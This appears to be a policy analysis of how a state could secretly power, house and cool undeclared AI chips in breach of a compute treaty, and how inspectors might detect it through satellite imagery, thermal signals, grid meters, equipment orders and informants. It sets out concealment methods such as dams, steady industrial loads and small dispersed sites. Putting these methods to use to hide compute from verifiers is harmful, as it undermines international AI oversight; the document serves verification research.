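A naval reactor would avoid the regular fuel deliveries that make diesel generators conspicuous. American submarine reactors run for about 30 years on their original fuel, so they need no tankers or pipeline after installation, and they produce no exhaust. Navies also keep their reactors at closed bases where foreign inspectors rarely go.

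The drawback is that each reactor makes little electricity. A submarine reactor might yield 30 to 50 MW if all its steam drove generators, but in a submarine most of the steam goes to the propeller. Russia's floating power station, the *Akademik Lomonosov*, has two reactors derived from an icebreaker design and produces 70 MW. Russia started building it in 2007 and connected it to a grid in late 2019. A 100 MW data center would need three such reactors, plus a fourth to cover refueling and repairs.

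Only six countries operate nuclear submarines, and they build them slowly. The United States has been completing fewer than two attack submarines a year. If it diverted three reactors to a data center, three submarines would be late, and other navies count submarines closely. A navy could take reactors from boats near retirement, but their fuel would be nearly spent and their machinery worn. A reactor of this kind also discards about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so the site has to be on the coast or a large river.

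Naval reactors are a poor choice for a state that wants to cheat quickly. They make more sense for a state that planned a decade ahead, wanted 50 or 100 MW and cared about concealment above everything else.

### A hidden program beneath a dam

In Plan A, the scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. In one branch, China cheats by building a covert AI program with about 500,000 H100-equivalents under a hydroelectric dam. The program would draw about 810 MW using real H100s with a PUE of 1.25, or about 400 MW if its chips were twice as efficient, which is roughly the average gain that Berg and Ho assume by the end of 2027. China's largest dam, Three Gorges, has 32 main turbines of 700 MW each, so the program would use the output of about 0.6 to 1.2 of these turbines.

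A dam is unusually well suited to powering an undeclared data center. Its generators are already running, often inside the structure or in a cavern, so the power need not cross public land. Cold water for cooling is plentiful. Building a dam takes years and involves tunneling, rock spoil and thousands of workers, so the crew for an extra hall would not stand out. A dam's output also varies with the river's flow, so a small shortfall looks like the effect of a dry month.

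An inspector can check that last point with physics. The power from falling water is

power in kW ≈ 9.81 × flow in m³/s × height in m × efficiency.

A hydroelectric plant with a drop of 100 meters and 90 percent efficiency generates about 0.88 MW for each cubic meter of water per second. A river that sends 10,000 cubic meters a second through the turbines should produce 8.8 GW. If the outgoing lines carry 400 MW less, the gap is 4.5 percent, and ordinary measurements of a river's flow can be wrong by about that much. A gap of 810 MW would be 9 percent, which an inspector with good flow data should catch. River temperature would be a poor guide in either case, because even 810 MW of heat would warm that much water by only 0.02°C.

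China is now building hydropower on a scale that would make the gap even smaller. The lower reaches of the Yarlung Tsangpo in Tibet could support 60 to 80 GW, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Yarlung Tsangpo Hydropower Fuels PRC’s Energy-Computing Strategy*. Officials say the project will mainly send power to the eastern provinces, and one planned link would carry over 43 billion kWh a year to the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao area, or about 4.9 GW on average. A 400 MW hall would use about 8 percent of that link's average power and less than 1 percent of 60 GW. But work on the dams began only in 2025, so an existing dam would be a better choice for a hidden hall this decade.

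In the scenario, the covert program very probably fails, mainly for reasons other than a lack of electricity. The AI Futures Project assumes that the program has only a tiny fraction of the world's chips and so needs over a decade to reach superintelligence. It also thinks, with less certainty, that other countries would very likely discover a project of that size.

### Large grids and small ones

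Epoch AI calculates that 30 GW of AI data centers would equal about a quarter of Japan's power supply, half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. The shares below for these three countries follow from those figures, and the rest come from approximate annual consumption.

| Country | Average power supply | Share taken by 100 MW | Share taken by 1 GW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 1,190 GW | 0.01% | 0.1% |
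| United States | 500 GW | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Japan | 120 GW | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| France | 60 GW | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Britain | 33 GW | 0.3% | 3% |
| United Arab Emirates | 19 GW | 0.5% | 5% |
| Singapore | 7 GW | 1.5% | 15% |

A gigawatt is hard to detect in the national electricity figures of China or the United States, which are rarely accurate to a tenth of a percent. Countries this large also have thousands of substations to choose from and domestic industries that can supply more. Local limits still apply, since a substation built for 200 MW can't deliver a gigawatt even in China, but there is usually a site somewhere in the country that already has what the project needs.

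A small state has fewer sites, imports its equipment and may have to cut off an important user to free the power. Some small states have more spare capacity than the table suggests. In parts of the Gulf, air conditioning roughly doubles demand between winter and summer, so some generation sits idle for months. A training run from December to February could use several gigawatts of it without rationing. The state would still need chips and a substation for the data hall, and would probably have to import both.

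Small exporters of hydropower have a surplus all year, but their customers would notice if they diverted it. Paraguay owns half of the 14 GW Itaipu dam and sells Brazil the part of its share that it doesn't use. If it held back a gigawatt for a hidden data center, the Brazilian grid operator would see the drop the same day.

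## Chips, buildings and cooling as limits on hidden power

Besides power, a cheating state needs undeclared chips and a cooled building for them. China probably has several hundred thousand smuggled H100-equivalents, which would draw roughly 300 to 900 MW. A state with that many chips would wait longest for the buildings and their electrical and cooling equipment, usually one to two years. A state with only a few thousand chips could power them almost at once, and its main delay would be finding more.

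### How many chips a state could hide

The best evidence on hidden chips comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have supplied them anyway. A treaty partner would have difficulty listing these chips because official sales records identify someone other than the current owner.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents (H100e) into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways, by counting chips that left lawful supply chains and by counting chips on sale in China.

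The first count starts from twelve alleged cases with about 282,000 H100e between them. Two cases make up nine-tenths of the total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. In the other, Bloomberg found that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find at its sites. Epoch AI discounted the allegations for error and then scaled them up for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

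smuggled chips ≈ reported chips that really arrived ÷ share of smuggling detected.

Nearly all the uncertainty in this estimate comes from the detection rate, as a rough calculation shows. If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all the others reached China, subtracting a fifth for inaccurate reporting leaves about 150,000 H100e. Dividing by Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25 percent gives roughly 600,000, and its extremes of 80 and 10 percent give 190,000 and 1.5 million. The full simulation for this method gave similar results, with a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI based the detection rate partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is weak evidence.

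The second count multiplies the number of Chinese sellers in 2024, 38 to 150, by the number of chips each could sell in a year, about 200 to 12,000. It gives a median of 700,000 and an upper end of 2.3 million. Epoch AI averaged the two results to get a narrower range, which is justified only if the methods' errors are unrelated, so that both are unlikely to be far off in the same direction. But both methods use some of the same cases, so the true range is probably wider than the published one.

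ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a lower median of 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Both estimates draw on a 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

Neither count goes beyond 2025, and the trade may have continued. Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that two Chinese firms have installed Blackwells, Nvidia's newer generation of chips, at a large Shanghai data center. *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) describes the hardware as racks, so buyers can apparently get whole systems as well as loose servers. Small shipments seem to matter much less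 than large ones. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth a total of $13.4 million, or about half a percent of the value of the Supermicro case.

Private companies own most smuggled chips, and some were bought a few hundred at a time. Beijing would have to collect the chips and connect them into clusters before a secret state program could use them. ChinaTalk adds that Nvidia would not service such clusters and that nobody knows how well other engineers could.

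China could also hide chips that it makes itself. ChinaTalk puts domestic production to date at about 904,000 H100e, more than three-quarters of it from Huawei, and no foreign seller has records of where those chips went. But every chip China hides is one fewer for its declared data centers, which are already short of them. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) reports that the plan calls for 80 percent domestic chips and that limited chip output could delay it beyond 2028.

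Of the 20.2 million chips produced worldwide, Koopmanschap and Barten can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, though a government that falsified its companies' records could hide more.

A later treaty would start from a much larger stock of chips. In AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the world has about 200 million H100e when the deal begins in 2029. The project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year earlier, it could obtain 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent interval), or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This estimate assumes competent American enforcement. Similarly, Astral Codex Ten says the two governments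 could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, which would leave 1.5 percent unaccounted for.

Readers of the scenario have quoted a median of 1.5 million H100e for a Chinese covert project. This is 0.75 percent of the 2029 stock, the midpoint of the interval. But when the top of a range is 14 times the bottom, the median is usually closer to the geometric midpoint, which here is about 750,000 H100e. The quoted figure also does not account for the chance of detection. It is probably best treated as what a diversion might collect if it went well. The covert program that the scenario puts under a dam has only 500,000 H100e.

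### Fewer megawatts for the same computing

At 1.3 kW each, 1.5 million H100s need about 2 GW of IT power, or 2.4 GW at the meter with a PUE of 1.25. Newer chips need much less power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at 946 MW for 1.112 million H100 equivalents, or 0.85 kW each. It lists Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that OpenAI uses, at 824 MW for 1.019 million, or 0.81 kW each.

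Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the computing power of five nearly identical buildings in Nebraska, each with about 79 MW of IT power. Google has finished three. As of May, it had not started the other two, which Epoch AI infers from the land Google has cleared.

| Building | In operation | H100e added | kW per H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 2.0 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 1.6 |
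| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 0.71 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 0.26 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 0.20 |

The whole site now has 199,000 H100e on 237 MW, and Epoch AI projects 904,000 on 395 MW, or 0.44 kW per H100e. From the first building to the last, computing per watt rises tenfold in a little over four years, a factor of about 1.7 per year. Scher and Thiergart cite a general trend of 1.6 per year, and Berg and Ho assumed 1.4. The lower rates are safer for treaty planners because the last two buildings in the table don't exist yet.

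The next table converts three possible hidden stocks into IT power.

| Hidden stock | All H100s (1.3 kW) | At Abilene's ratio (0.81 kW) | At Omaha's projected ratio (0.44 kW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 290,000 H100e | 380 MW | 230 MW | 130 MW |
| 660,000 H100e | 860 MW | 530 MW | 290 MW |
| 1.5 million H100e | 2 GW | 1.2 GW | 660 MW |

The first column is probably too high even for today's smuggled chips, because Epoch AI thinks about half of those arriving in 2025 were Blackwells. It is certainly too high for 2029. If the world's stock grows from 20 million to 200 million H100e by then, nine-tenths of it will be newer than the chips in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, and 1.5 million H100e might need around 1 GW or less.

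A fixed power cap therefore allows more computing every year. A state limited to 1 GW of IT power could run about 770,000 H100e with H100s, 1.2 million at Abilene's ratio and 2.3 million at the ratio projected for Omaha. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, treaty members would have to cut the cap by 37.5 percent annually to hold computing constant, which halves it about every 18 months. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, they would have to halve the cap every two years. Governments seem unlikely to agree to such cuts in advance, and even less likely to renegotiate the cap each time.

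More efficient chips also give a cheater more ways to power a hidden cluster. xAI trained Grok 4 on roughly 100,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. A cluster of that size needs 130 MW if it uses actual H100s, which would take a converted smelter or a few trailer-mounted turbines. With the chips projected for Omaha's fifth building, it needs 20 MW, and a medium-sized factory may already have a grid connection that large.

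Chips don't become more efficient after they are made. A smuggled H100 will still draw 1.3 kW in 2030, and Chinese chips draw more for the same work. A Huawei cluster of 384 Ascend 910C chips uses about 560 kW, or 1.9 kW per H100e at ChinaTalk's conversion rate. If a treaty capped power and also controlled new chips, the hidden stock would age and continue to need a lot of power. If new, more efficient chips kept reaching the cheating state, the cap would become ineffective within a few years. A power cap is meant to back up chip controls, but it works well only while those controls keep new chips away from that state.

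H100e is also an imperfect unit because it compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and leaves out memory and software. A cluster with a high rating may therefore train models less well than expected.

### Halls and cooling

Modern AI chips take up little space for the power they use. According to Epoch AI, an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell chips is a little over two meters tall, covers about half a square meter and uses more than 100 kW, ten times as much as an ordinary data center rack. A thousand of these racks would use over 100 MW and cover about 500 square meters, not counting aisles, pipes and power equipment. A state could fit them into many existing factories.

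Getting rid of the heat takes far more room. In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to a loop of water, which carries it outside. A water-cooled chiller then sends the heat to a tower where some of the water evaporates, while an air-cooled chiller blows outside air across its coils. Evaporating enough water to remove 100 MW takes about

100 MW ÷ 2.4 MJ per kg ≈ 42 kg per second,

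or 3,600 cubic meters a day. That would fill 120 tankers of 30 cubic meters, so the site needs a large water main or a river. Air-cooled chillers use much less water but more electricity. A state could also pump river water through the site and return it warm. To keep the temperature rise to 5°C, it would need nearly 5 cubic meters a second.

Old chips are simpler to cool. Nvidia's standard H100 server is air-cooled, so a state with a stock of H100s could use large fans and air conditioning in a plain industrial building, but it would need more power.

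Construction times depend mostly on what is already there.

| Project | Starting point | Capacity | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | existing factory building | about 100,000 H100s at first | 122 days |
| Nebius, New Jersey, first phase | new prefabricated building | 50 MW | 10 to 11 months |
| Google Omaha, building 3 | cleared land on a working campus | 79 MW of IT power | 20 months |
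| Stargate Abilene | open land | 1.2 GW | about 2 years (planned) |

xAI finished Colossus in about four months by using an existing building and its own turbines, after others had told it to expect two years. Google was putting the roof on the third building at Omaha in March 2025, and it needed another 15 months before the building could operate. Most of the work in a new data center comes after the shell is up, so reusing an old building saves a state only part of the time unless it also has the cooling and electrical equipment ready.

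The New Jersey project is the best test of how much prefabrication helps. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked it by satellite. In March 2025, the developer, DataOne, planned to deliver 50 MW to the cloud company Nebius in four months, using precast walls and factory-built modules. The shell went up remarkably fast, but late deliveries then delayed the project by two months, and fitting the mechanical and electrical systems took far longer than planned. DataOne delivered the first 25 MW in about October, but workers were still installing chillers for the second 25 MW in mid-December. Knuhtsen and colleagues think the 50 MW phase was complete in January or February 2026, which they still consider very fast.

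DataOne had never built a data center in the United States, and a second project might go better. Knuhtsen and colleagues say prefabrication is already well established in China, where it also reduces the need for skilled workers on site. This would also help a cheating state because fewer people would know about the project. But cooling equipment may become harder to get. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect one type, which they don't name publicly, to be the industry's next big bottleneck.

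### The dispute over American delays

In 2026 many news outlets reported that half of the data center capacity due in the United States that year faced delay or cancellation. If that were true of serious projects, it would suggest that even rich companies with government support struggle to build on time, and that a cheating state would struggle too.

The claim grew out of an April 1 Bloomberg article about America's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Bloomberg used data from the research company Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW of data center capacity to open in 2026 but found only about 5 GW under construction. Other outlets turned the gap into a headline about canceled data centers.

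Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the count includes too little construction and too many announcements. They say the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW of their own data centers under construction, excluding those built by outside developers. They also say most of the missing 7 GW consists of early announcements of capacity that nobody should have expected in 2026. One developer, for example, promised 300 MW that year at a 5 GW campus for which satellite images show no physical progress. In Texas, companies have asked to connect more than 410 GW of large loads to a grid whose record demand is about 85 GW. Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1 percent for data centers that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for those they rent.

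SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, and a forecast that hardly changes can still be wrong. But its explanation of the gap is convincing, because canceling a project that had no site, equipment or financing doesn't slow any construction. Anyone estimating breakout should therefore use delays in projects that were under way rather than the headline figure.

Some of those delays were serious. Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that has moved into AI, planned to start delivering capacity at sites including Denton, Texas, by the middle of 2025. It later promised the cloud company CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of the year, but in late October several buildings at Denton still had no chillers. The company blamed weather, permits and design changes for new Nvidia hardware. In New Mexico, SemiAnalysis moved its estimate of when an Oracle campus would first have power from 2027 to 2029, because the site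 needs a new gas pipeline and the state refused a route across its land. A government could override that refusal, but it couldn't prevent bad weather or install chillers that weren't finished.

The first phase in New Jersey took about two and a half times as long as planned. A state building its first secret data center might well fall as far behind schedule, particularly if it excluded experienced contractors. Other governments shouldn't count on such a delay, though, since xAI had never built data centers on that scale either.

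### Which wait is longest

A state with 660,000 hidden H100e would need 530 MW at Abilene's ratio. If it has an energized site but no halls, building the halls is the slowest step. It might open the first 50 MW after 10 to 11 months and the rest after about 20 months, provided it builds the halls side by side. If the site also lacks a substation, a state that makes its own transformers can get them in about a year, while the halls are still going up. An importer at the back of the transformer queue would wait about two and a half years, and power would again be the limit. A state that already has suitable buildings, chillers and transformers could finish the work in four months to a year.

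A state with 10,000 hidden H100e would be limited by chips rather than power. Even if they were all H100s, they would need only 13 MW, which an existing factory could probably supply, and a few air-cooled halls might be ready within months. But the cluster would be a tenth the size of the one Grok 4 used, and the state would need more chips to compete with the leading models of 2025, let alone later ones.

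Epoch AI's median estimate is that Chinese buyers received about 480,000 smuggled H100e in 2025, or 40,000 a month. At that rate, a secret program that captured a tenth of the trade would need roughly two years to collect 100,000 H100e. At the 2024 rate, which was a third as high, it would need more than six years. A treaty that closed the main smuggling routes would lengthen the wait, and few countries have a black market as large as China's.

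For projects above a gigawatt, chips are probably the slowest step, except for a state that hid its chips before the treaty began. At the full 2025 smuggling rate, 1.5 million H100e would take about three years to arrive, longer than it takes to build a large power plant in China. Berg and Ho concluded the same about their American project.

A treaty could also help a state find a building for hidden chips sooner. If governments moved declared chips to a small number of audited sites, as Plan A proposes, the vacated data centers would still have live substations, working chillers and empty racks. A state with hidden chips could start using one of them within weeks, so inspectors would need to disable the cooling or the power connection at each site when the declared chips left.

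## How hidden power capacity could be detected

Outsiders can probably find an ordinary data center that draws 10 MW or more, mainly because satellites can photograph its cooling equipment. Nobody has published a comparable test for sites that a government is trying to hide, and hidden sites of 10 to 100 MW might escape notice. Proving that a suspicious building contains undeclared AI chips takes much longer than spotting the building.

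| Signal | What inspectors measure | Whose help they need | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction and cooling equipment | shapes in satellite images | nobody's | below about 10 MW |
| Waste heat | surface temperatures | nobody's for satellites, the host state's for drones | no published limit; drone tests covered units of about 50 MW |
| Grid load | electricity use at each connection | the utility's | around 10 MW, where many ordinary users look the same |
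| Equipment orders | purchases, deliveries and waiting times | suppliers' and customs agencies' | waiting times reveal little below tens of gigawatts |
| People | reports from workers, defectors and spies | the informants' | no fixed size, but fewer people know about a small site |

### Satellite images

According to Epoch AI, three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: rows of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Only the cooling is hard to do without. A cheating state could leave out the generators, and in China a roof often covers the substation.

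Cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of power. Epoch AI estimates how much heat each unit can remove from features such as the number and size of its fans, and then calculates

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. In theory the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Actual errors have been smaller. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, the model's result was 77 to 118 percent of it, and Epoch AI thinks 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4. But it tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so errors at an unfamiliar site may be larger. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another is worse. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model gave an impossible 1.5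 GW for one building, because Epoch AI had taken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

The model's usual error, a factor of 1.4, hardly matters when an inspector has just found an undeclared 100 MW site, but it makes under-reporting at a declared site hard to detect. If a state reports 200 MW and uses 300 MW, the true figure is 1.5 times the reported one, only just outside that error.

Epoch AI's survey of AI data centers is the largest public test of how many sites outsiders can locate. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that the survey covered about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power in November 2025. By December 3, 2026, coverage had reached 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly on the United States, so the rest are not necessarily hard to find. It says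 it has probably missed many sites below 100 MW. The survey is also a poor guide to how easily secret sites could be found, because Epoch AI finds most of its candidates through news reports, company announcements and other sources that a cheating state would try to suppress. Even some ordinary sites lack the main visual clue, which is fans outside the building. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious outside fans, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

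The Federation of American Scientists studied two known sites in 2026. At xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the federation's analyst inferred that a new substation could supply about 150 MW because it was roughly the size of the neighboring one. This estimate matched the local utility's plans. The federation concluded that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poor for finding an unknown one, since even a very large data hall can look like any other big building.

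### The 10 MW limit

Software might do the searching instead. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer tested a classifier, a program that decides whether a satellite image contains a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, at 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. They don't say how many sites the sample contained, which makes the perfect score on large sites hard to interpret. If there were 20 large sites, a classifier that misses one in eight would still find all of them about 7 percent of the time. They also don't report how often it mistook other buildings for data centers, which would matter a great deal in searching a whole country.

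The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's real limit could be well below 10. A better argument for a limit near 10 MW is the change in cooling equipment as sites get smaller:

| Size of site | Power | Usual cooling | How common the equipment is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | cooling towers or large chiller plants | 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
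| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | packaged air conditioners | on 43% of US commercial buildings |

A 10 MW data center fits in about 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual. A 1 MW data center doesn't look unusual from the outside.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most ordinary sites down to about 10,000 H100e. They cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e that a state actively hides, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that they have little evidence, and call active concealment "under-investigated". The 10 MW figure comes from Clymer's analysis alone, more effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. Koopmanschap and Barten assess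 only technical feasibility, not legal obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other.

The conversion of 1 kW per H100e will also go out of date. With the chips that Epoch AI projects for Google's fifth building in Omaha, a 10 MW site could run about 50,000 H100e, instead of the 10,000 that the conversion implies.

### Heat and sound

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat, so a thermal camera can show whether the equipment is running. SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, flew a thermal drone over a campus in Red Oak, Texas, in January 2026 and found a 52 MW unit operating that an industry database still listed as under construction. In March, it found a 50 MW unit at Vineland completely cold, although the unit's cooling was installed and its reported start date was the previous October. This seems to be the New Jersey project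 where Knuhtsen and colleagues thought the first 50 MW was complete by February. Both accounts could be right if the builder had finished halls that the customer wasn't yet using.

Unlike a drone, a satellite doesn't need the host state's permission. The British company SatVu launched a thermal satellite with a resolution of 3.5 meters in March 2026. It says a future constellation could pass over a site up to 20 times a day, and it wants to monitor steel and cement plants as well as data centers, according to DataCentreNews UK. Nobody seems to have published a test of how small a data center such a satellite could find. Data centers at factories that are already hot would be the hardest to detect, since an inspector would have to distinguish the chips' heat from the furnaces' heat.

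Water can hide heat too. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined a 150 to 200 MW cluster on the seabed, far larger than the 2.3 MW of the biggest underwater project now running. The warming at the surface depends on how much water carries the heat away:

temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width × depth).

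In a calm lake with a current of 0.005 meters a second, 150 MW of heat spread across 300 meters of water 35 meters deep warms the water by about 0.7°C. In summer, when only the top layer mixes, the rise could reach 2.4°C. Sea temperatures vary naturally by 0.3 to 0.5°C, so a satellite might detect a cluster in a lake. It probably wouldn't detect one off an open coast, where currents are much faster.

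Listening for the hum of an undersea site's transformers works slightly better, because they hum at twice the frequency of the grid. But a sensor would have to be within about 5 to 20 km, usually inside the state's territorial waters, and ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency. Teague and colleagues think construction would be much easier to detect, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables, and outsiders can track them. Repairs would also attract attention. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted about every three hours, and fixing such faults often requires someone to work on the hardware in person. Teague and colleagues therefore expect a cheating state to prefer an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

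At an underground site, inspectors could use sensors to detect the vibration of fans and compressors. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search for sites, because the sensors have to be nearby.

### Why a steady industrial load hides a data center

A meter records the total power drawn by everything behind it. Suppose an office park uses 20 MW by day and 5 MW at night. If someone adds a data center that draws a constant 20 MW, the night load rises to 25 MW, and the change is obvious. But if a chemical plant already draws a constant 100 MW, adding the same data center produces a constant 120 MW. The record is still flat, and factories increase their consumption for many lawful reasons. If the plant also cuts its own use by 20 MW, the total stays at 100 MW, and only the drop in the plant's output reveals the change, as at a smelter.

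A search of utility records would also turn up many innocent users. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount according to its source. Bitcoin mines look even more like AI data centers than factories do, because they also run rows of computers day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

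Billing meters typically record averages over 15 minutes or more, which hides the sub-second swings in power use that AI training causes. A meter that sampled many times a second might distinguish a training run from a smelter, unless batteries smoothed the load, as they already do at some lawful data centers.

Utility records can reveal hidden capacity only if the utility hands over honest ones. A state running a hidden program would probably control the utility too, so inspectors would want their own meters on the grid. Those meters would miss power from a site's own generators, so inspectors would also have to watch the site's gas supply or fuel deliveries.

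### Equipment orders

A hidden data center still needs transformers and chillers, so equipment supply could reveal it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, predicted that waits for Chinese generators and transformers would "start to lengthen mysteriously", a sign that China was quietly diverting equipment to its own data centers. In a footnote that weakens this claim, the Harrises concede that outsiders would attribute the delays to higher demand, competition for rush orders and ordinary shipping problems. Perrigo brought the claim to a wider audience in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, but left out the footnote.

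Demand is a good explanation for longer transformer waits in 2026. *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* (Pan, 2026) reports that China makes about 60 percent of the world's transformers and that its exports rose 36 percent in 2025 to a record $8.9 billion. *Transformer Makers in China See Booming Exports, Production Backlogs till 2027* (SMM, 2026) describes factories at full capacity. The average price per unit rose by about a third, so unit exports grew only about 2 percent (1.36 ÷ 1.33 ≈ 1.02). They could have grown this slowly because factories had no spare capacity or because foreign buyers were ordering larger units, so the figures alone don't confirm a suspicion that China was holding transformers back.

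Transformer lead times are also far too weak a signal to reveal the amounts of capacity that matter here. A gigawatt needs about ten large transformers. At a guessed price of $5 million each, they would cost $50 million, or 0.6 percent of China's transformer exports in 2025. Taking all ten from foreign buyers would lengthen a 128-week wait by about five days. Lead times already differ by a year or more from one survey to the next, so the change would stand out only if China diverted enough transformers for tens of gigawatts.

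Records of individual orders are more useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that data centers contain many specialized components besides chips, so documents from those components' suppliers could help reveal hidden sites. Treaty partners could ask for such records abroad if the state imported its equipment, but not if it made its own.

C4ADS used Chinese government records to find that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of much larger contracts. That is a small number compared with the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers brought in, and a secret program presumably wouldn't publish its contracts.

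### People who talk

Informants can describe what is inside a building, which satellite cameras cannot see. Scher and Thiergart include spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews in this category. They rate its feasibility as high and say it would take less than a year to put into use. A UN (2025) advisory brief also recommends whistleblower protections, though mainly so that employees can vouch for their companies' statements about their AI work.

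The chance of a leak depends on how many people know. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of revealing the project in a given year, then

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If *p*, each person's chance of leaking the secret within a year, is 0.1 percent (an invented figure), the chance of a leak that year is 63 percent with 1,000 people, about 10 percent with 100, and 1 percent with ten. Hawesville needs up to 1,000 construction workers, so a secret site of that size is probably most likely to be exposed while it is being built. The formula is too simple, because most electricians on a project may not know what the building is for, and fear of punishment would lower *p* for everyone at once.

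Splitting the capacity among many small sites helps a state evade satellites but not necessarily informants. Engineers have to write the software that joins the sites into one training run, and they know about the whole program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly argues that whistleblower programs could still work if developers spread training over fairly small clusters.

### From suspicion to proof

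Cleared land is often the first visible sign of a new data center, but it gives little indication of what will be built. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the Federation of American Scientists found fenced construction yards in a satellite image from May 2024, five months before the developer announced a data center there. The cooling equipment and substation, which identify a site as a data center, are usually installed near the end, after the roof and walls, as the chillers were at the New Jersey project.

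Analysts might spot a suspicious site in satellite images more than a year before a new campus starts up, but be unable to confirm what it is until the last few months. If a state reuses an existing factory, the early signs may never appear, and the first clue could be new chillers or a warm roof.

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 candidate buildings hides a data center, and a test flags 90 percent of the hidden data centers and 1 percent of the other buildings. Out of 100,000 buildings, it flags 90 real violations and 999 false alarms, so a flagged building has only an 8 percent chance of being a violation. If a second, unrelated test with the same accuracy also flags the building, the chance rises to 89 percent. Combining satellite images with power records or an informant's report therefore gives much stronger evidence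 than taking more images. But two tests can fail together, because a state that hides a building's cooling has probably thought about hiding its electricity use as well.

Secrecy around a project is also weak evidence that a state is hiding power capacity. American companies routinely hide ordinary projects behind shell companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*.

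Proving that a site contains hidden capacity usually requires inspectors to go inside. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, in which inspectors can demand to visit a suspicious site. Inspectors could count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the treaty's register. If the state refuses, or delays the visit for weeks, that adds to suspicion but doesn't prove a violation, because a military base may have other secrets to protect. Finding the chips may not settle who is responsible, since the government could blame a private company.

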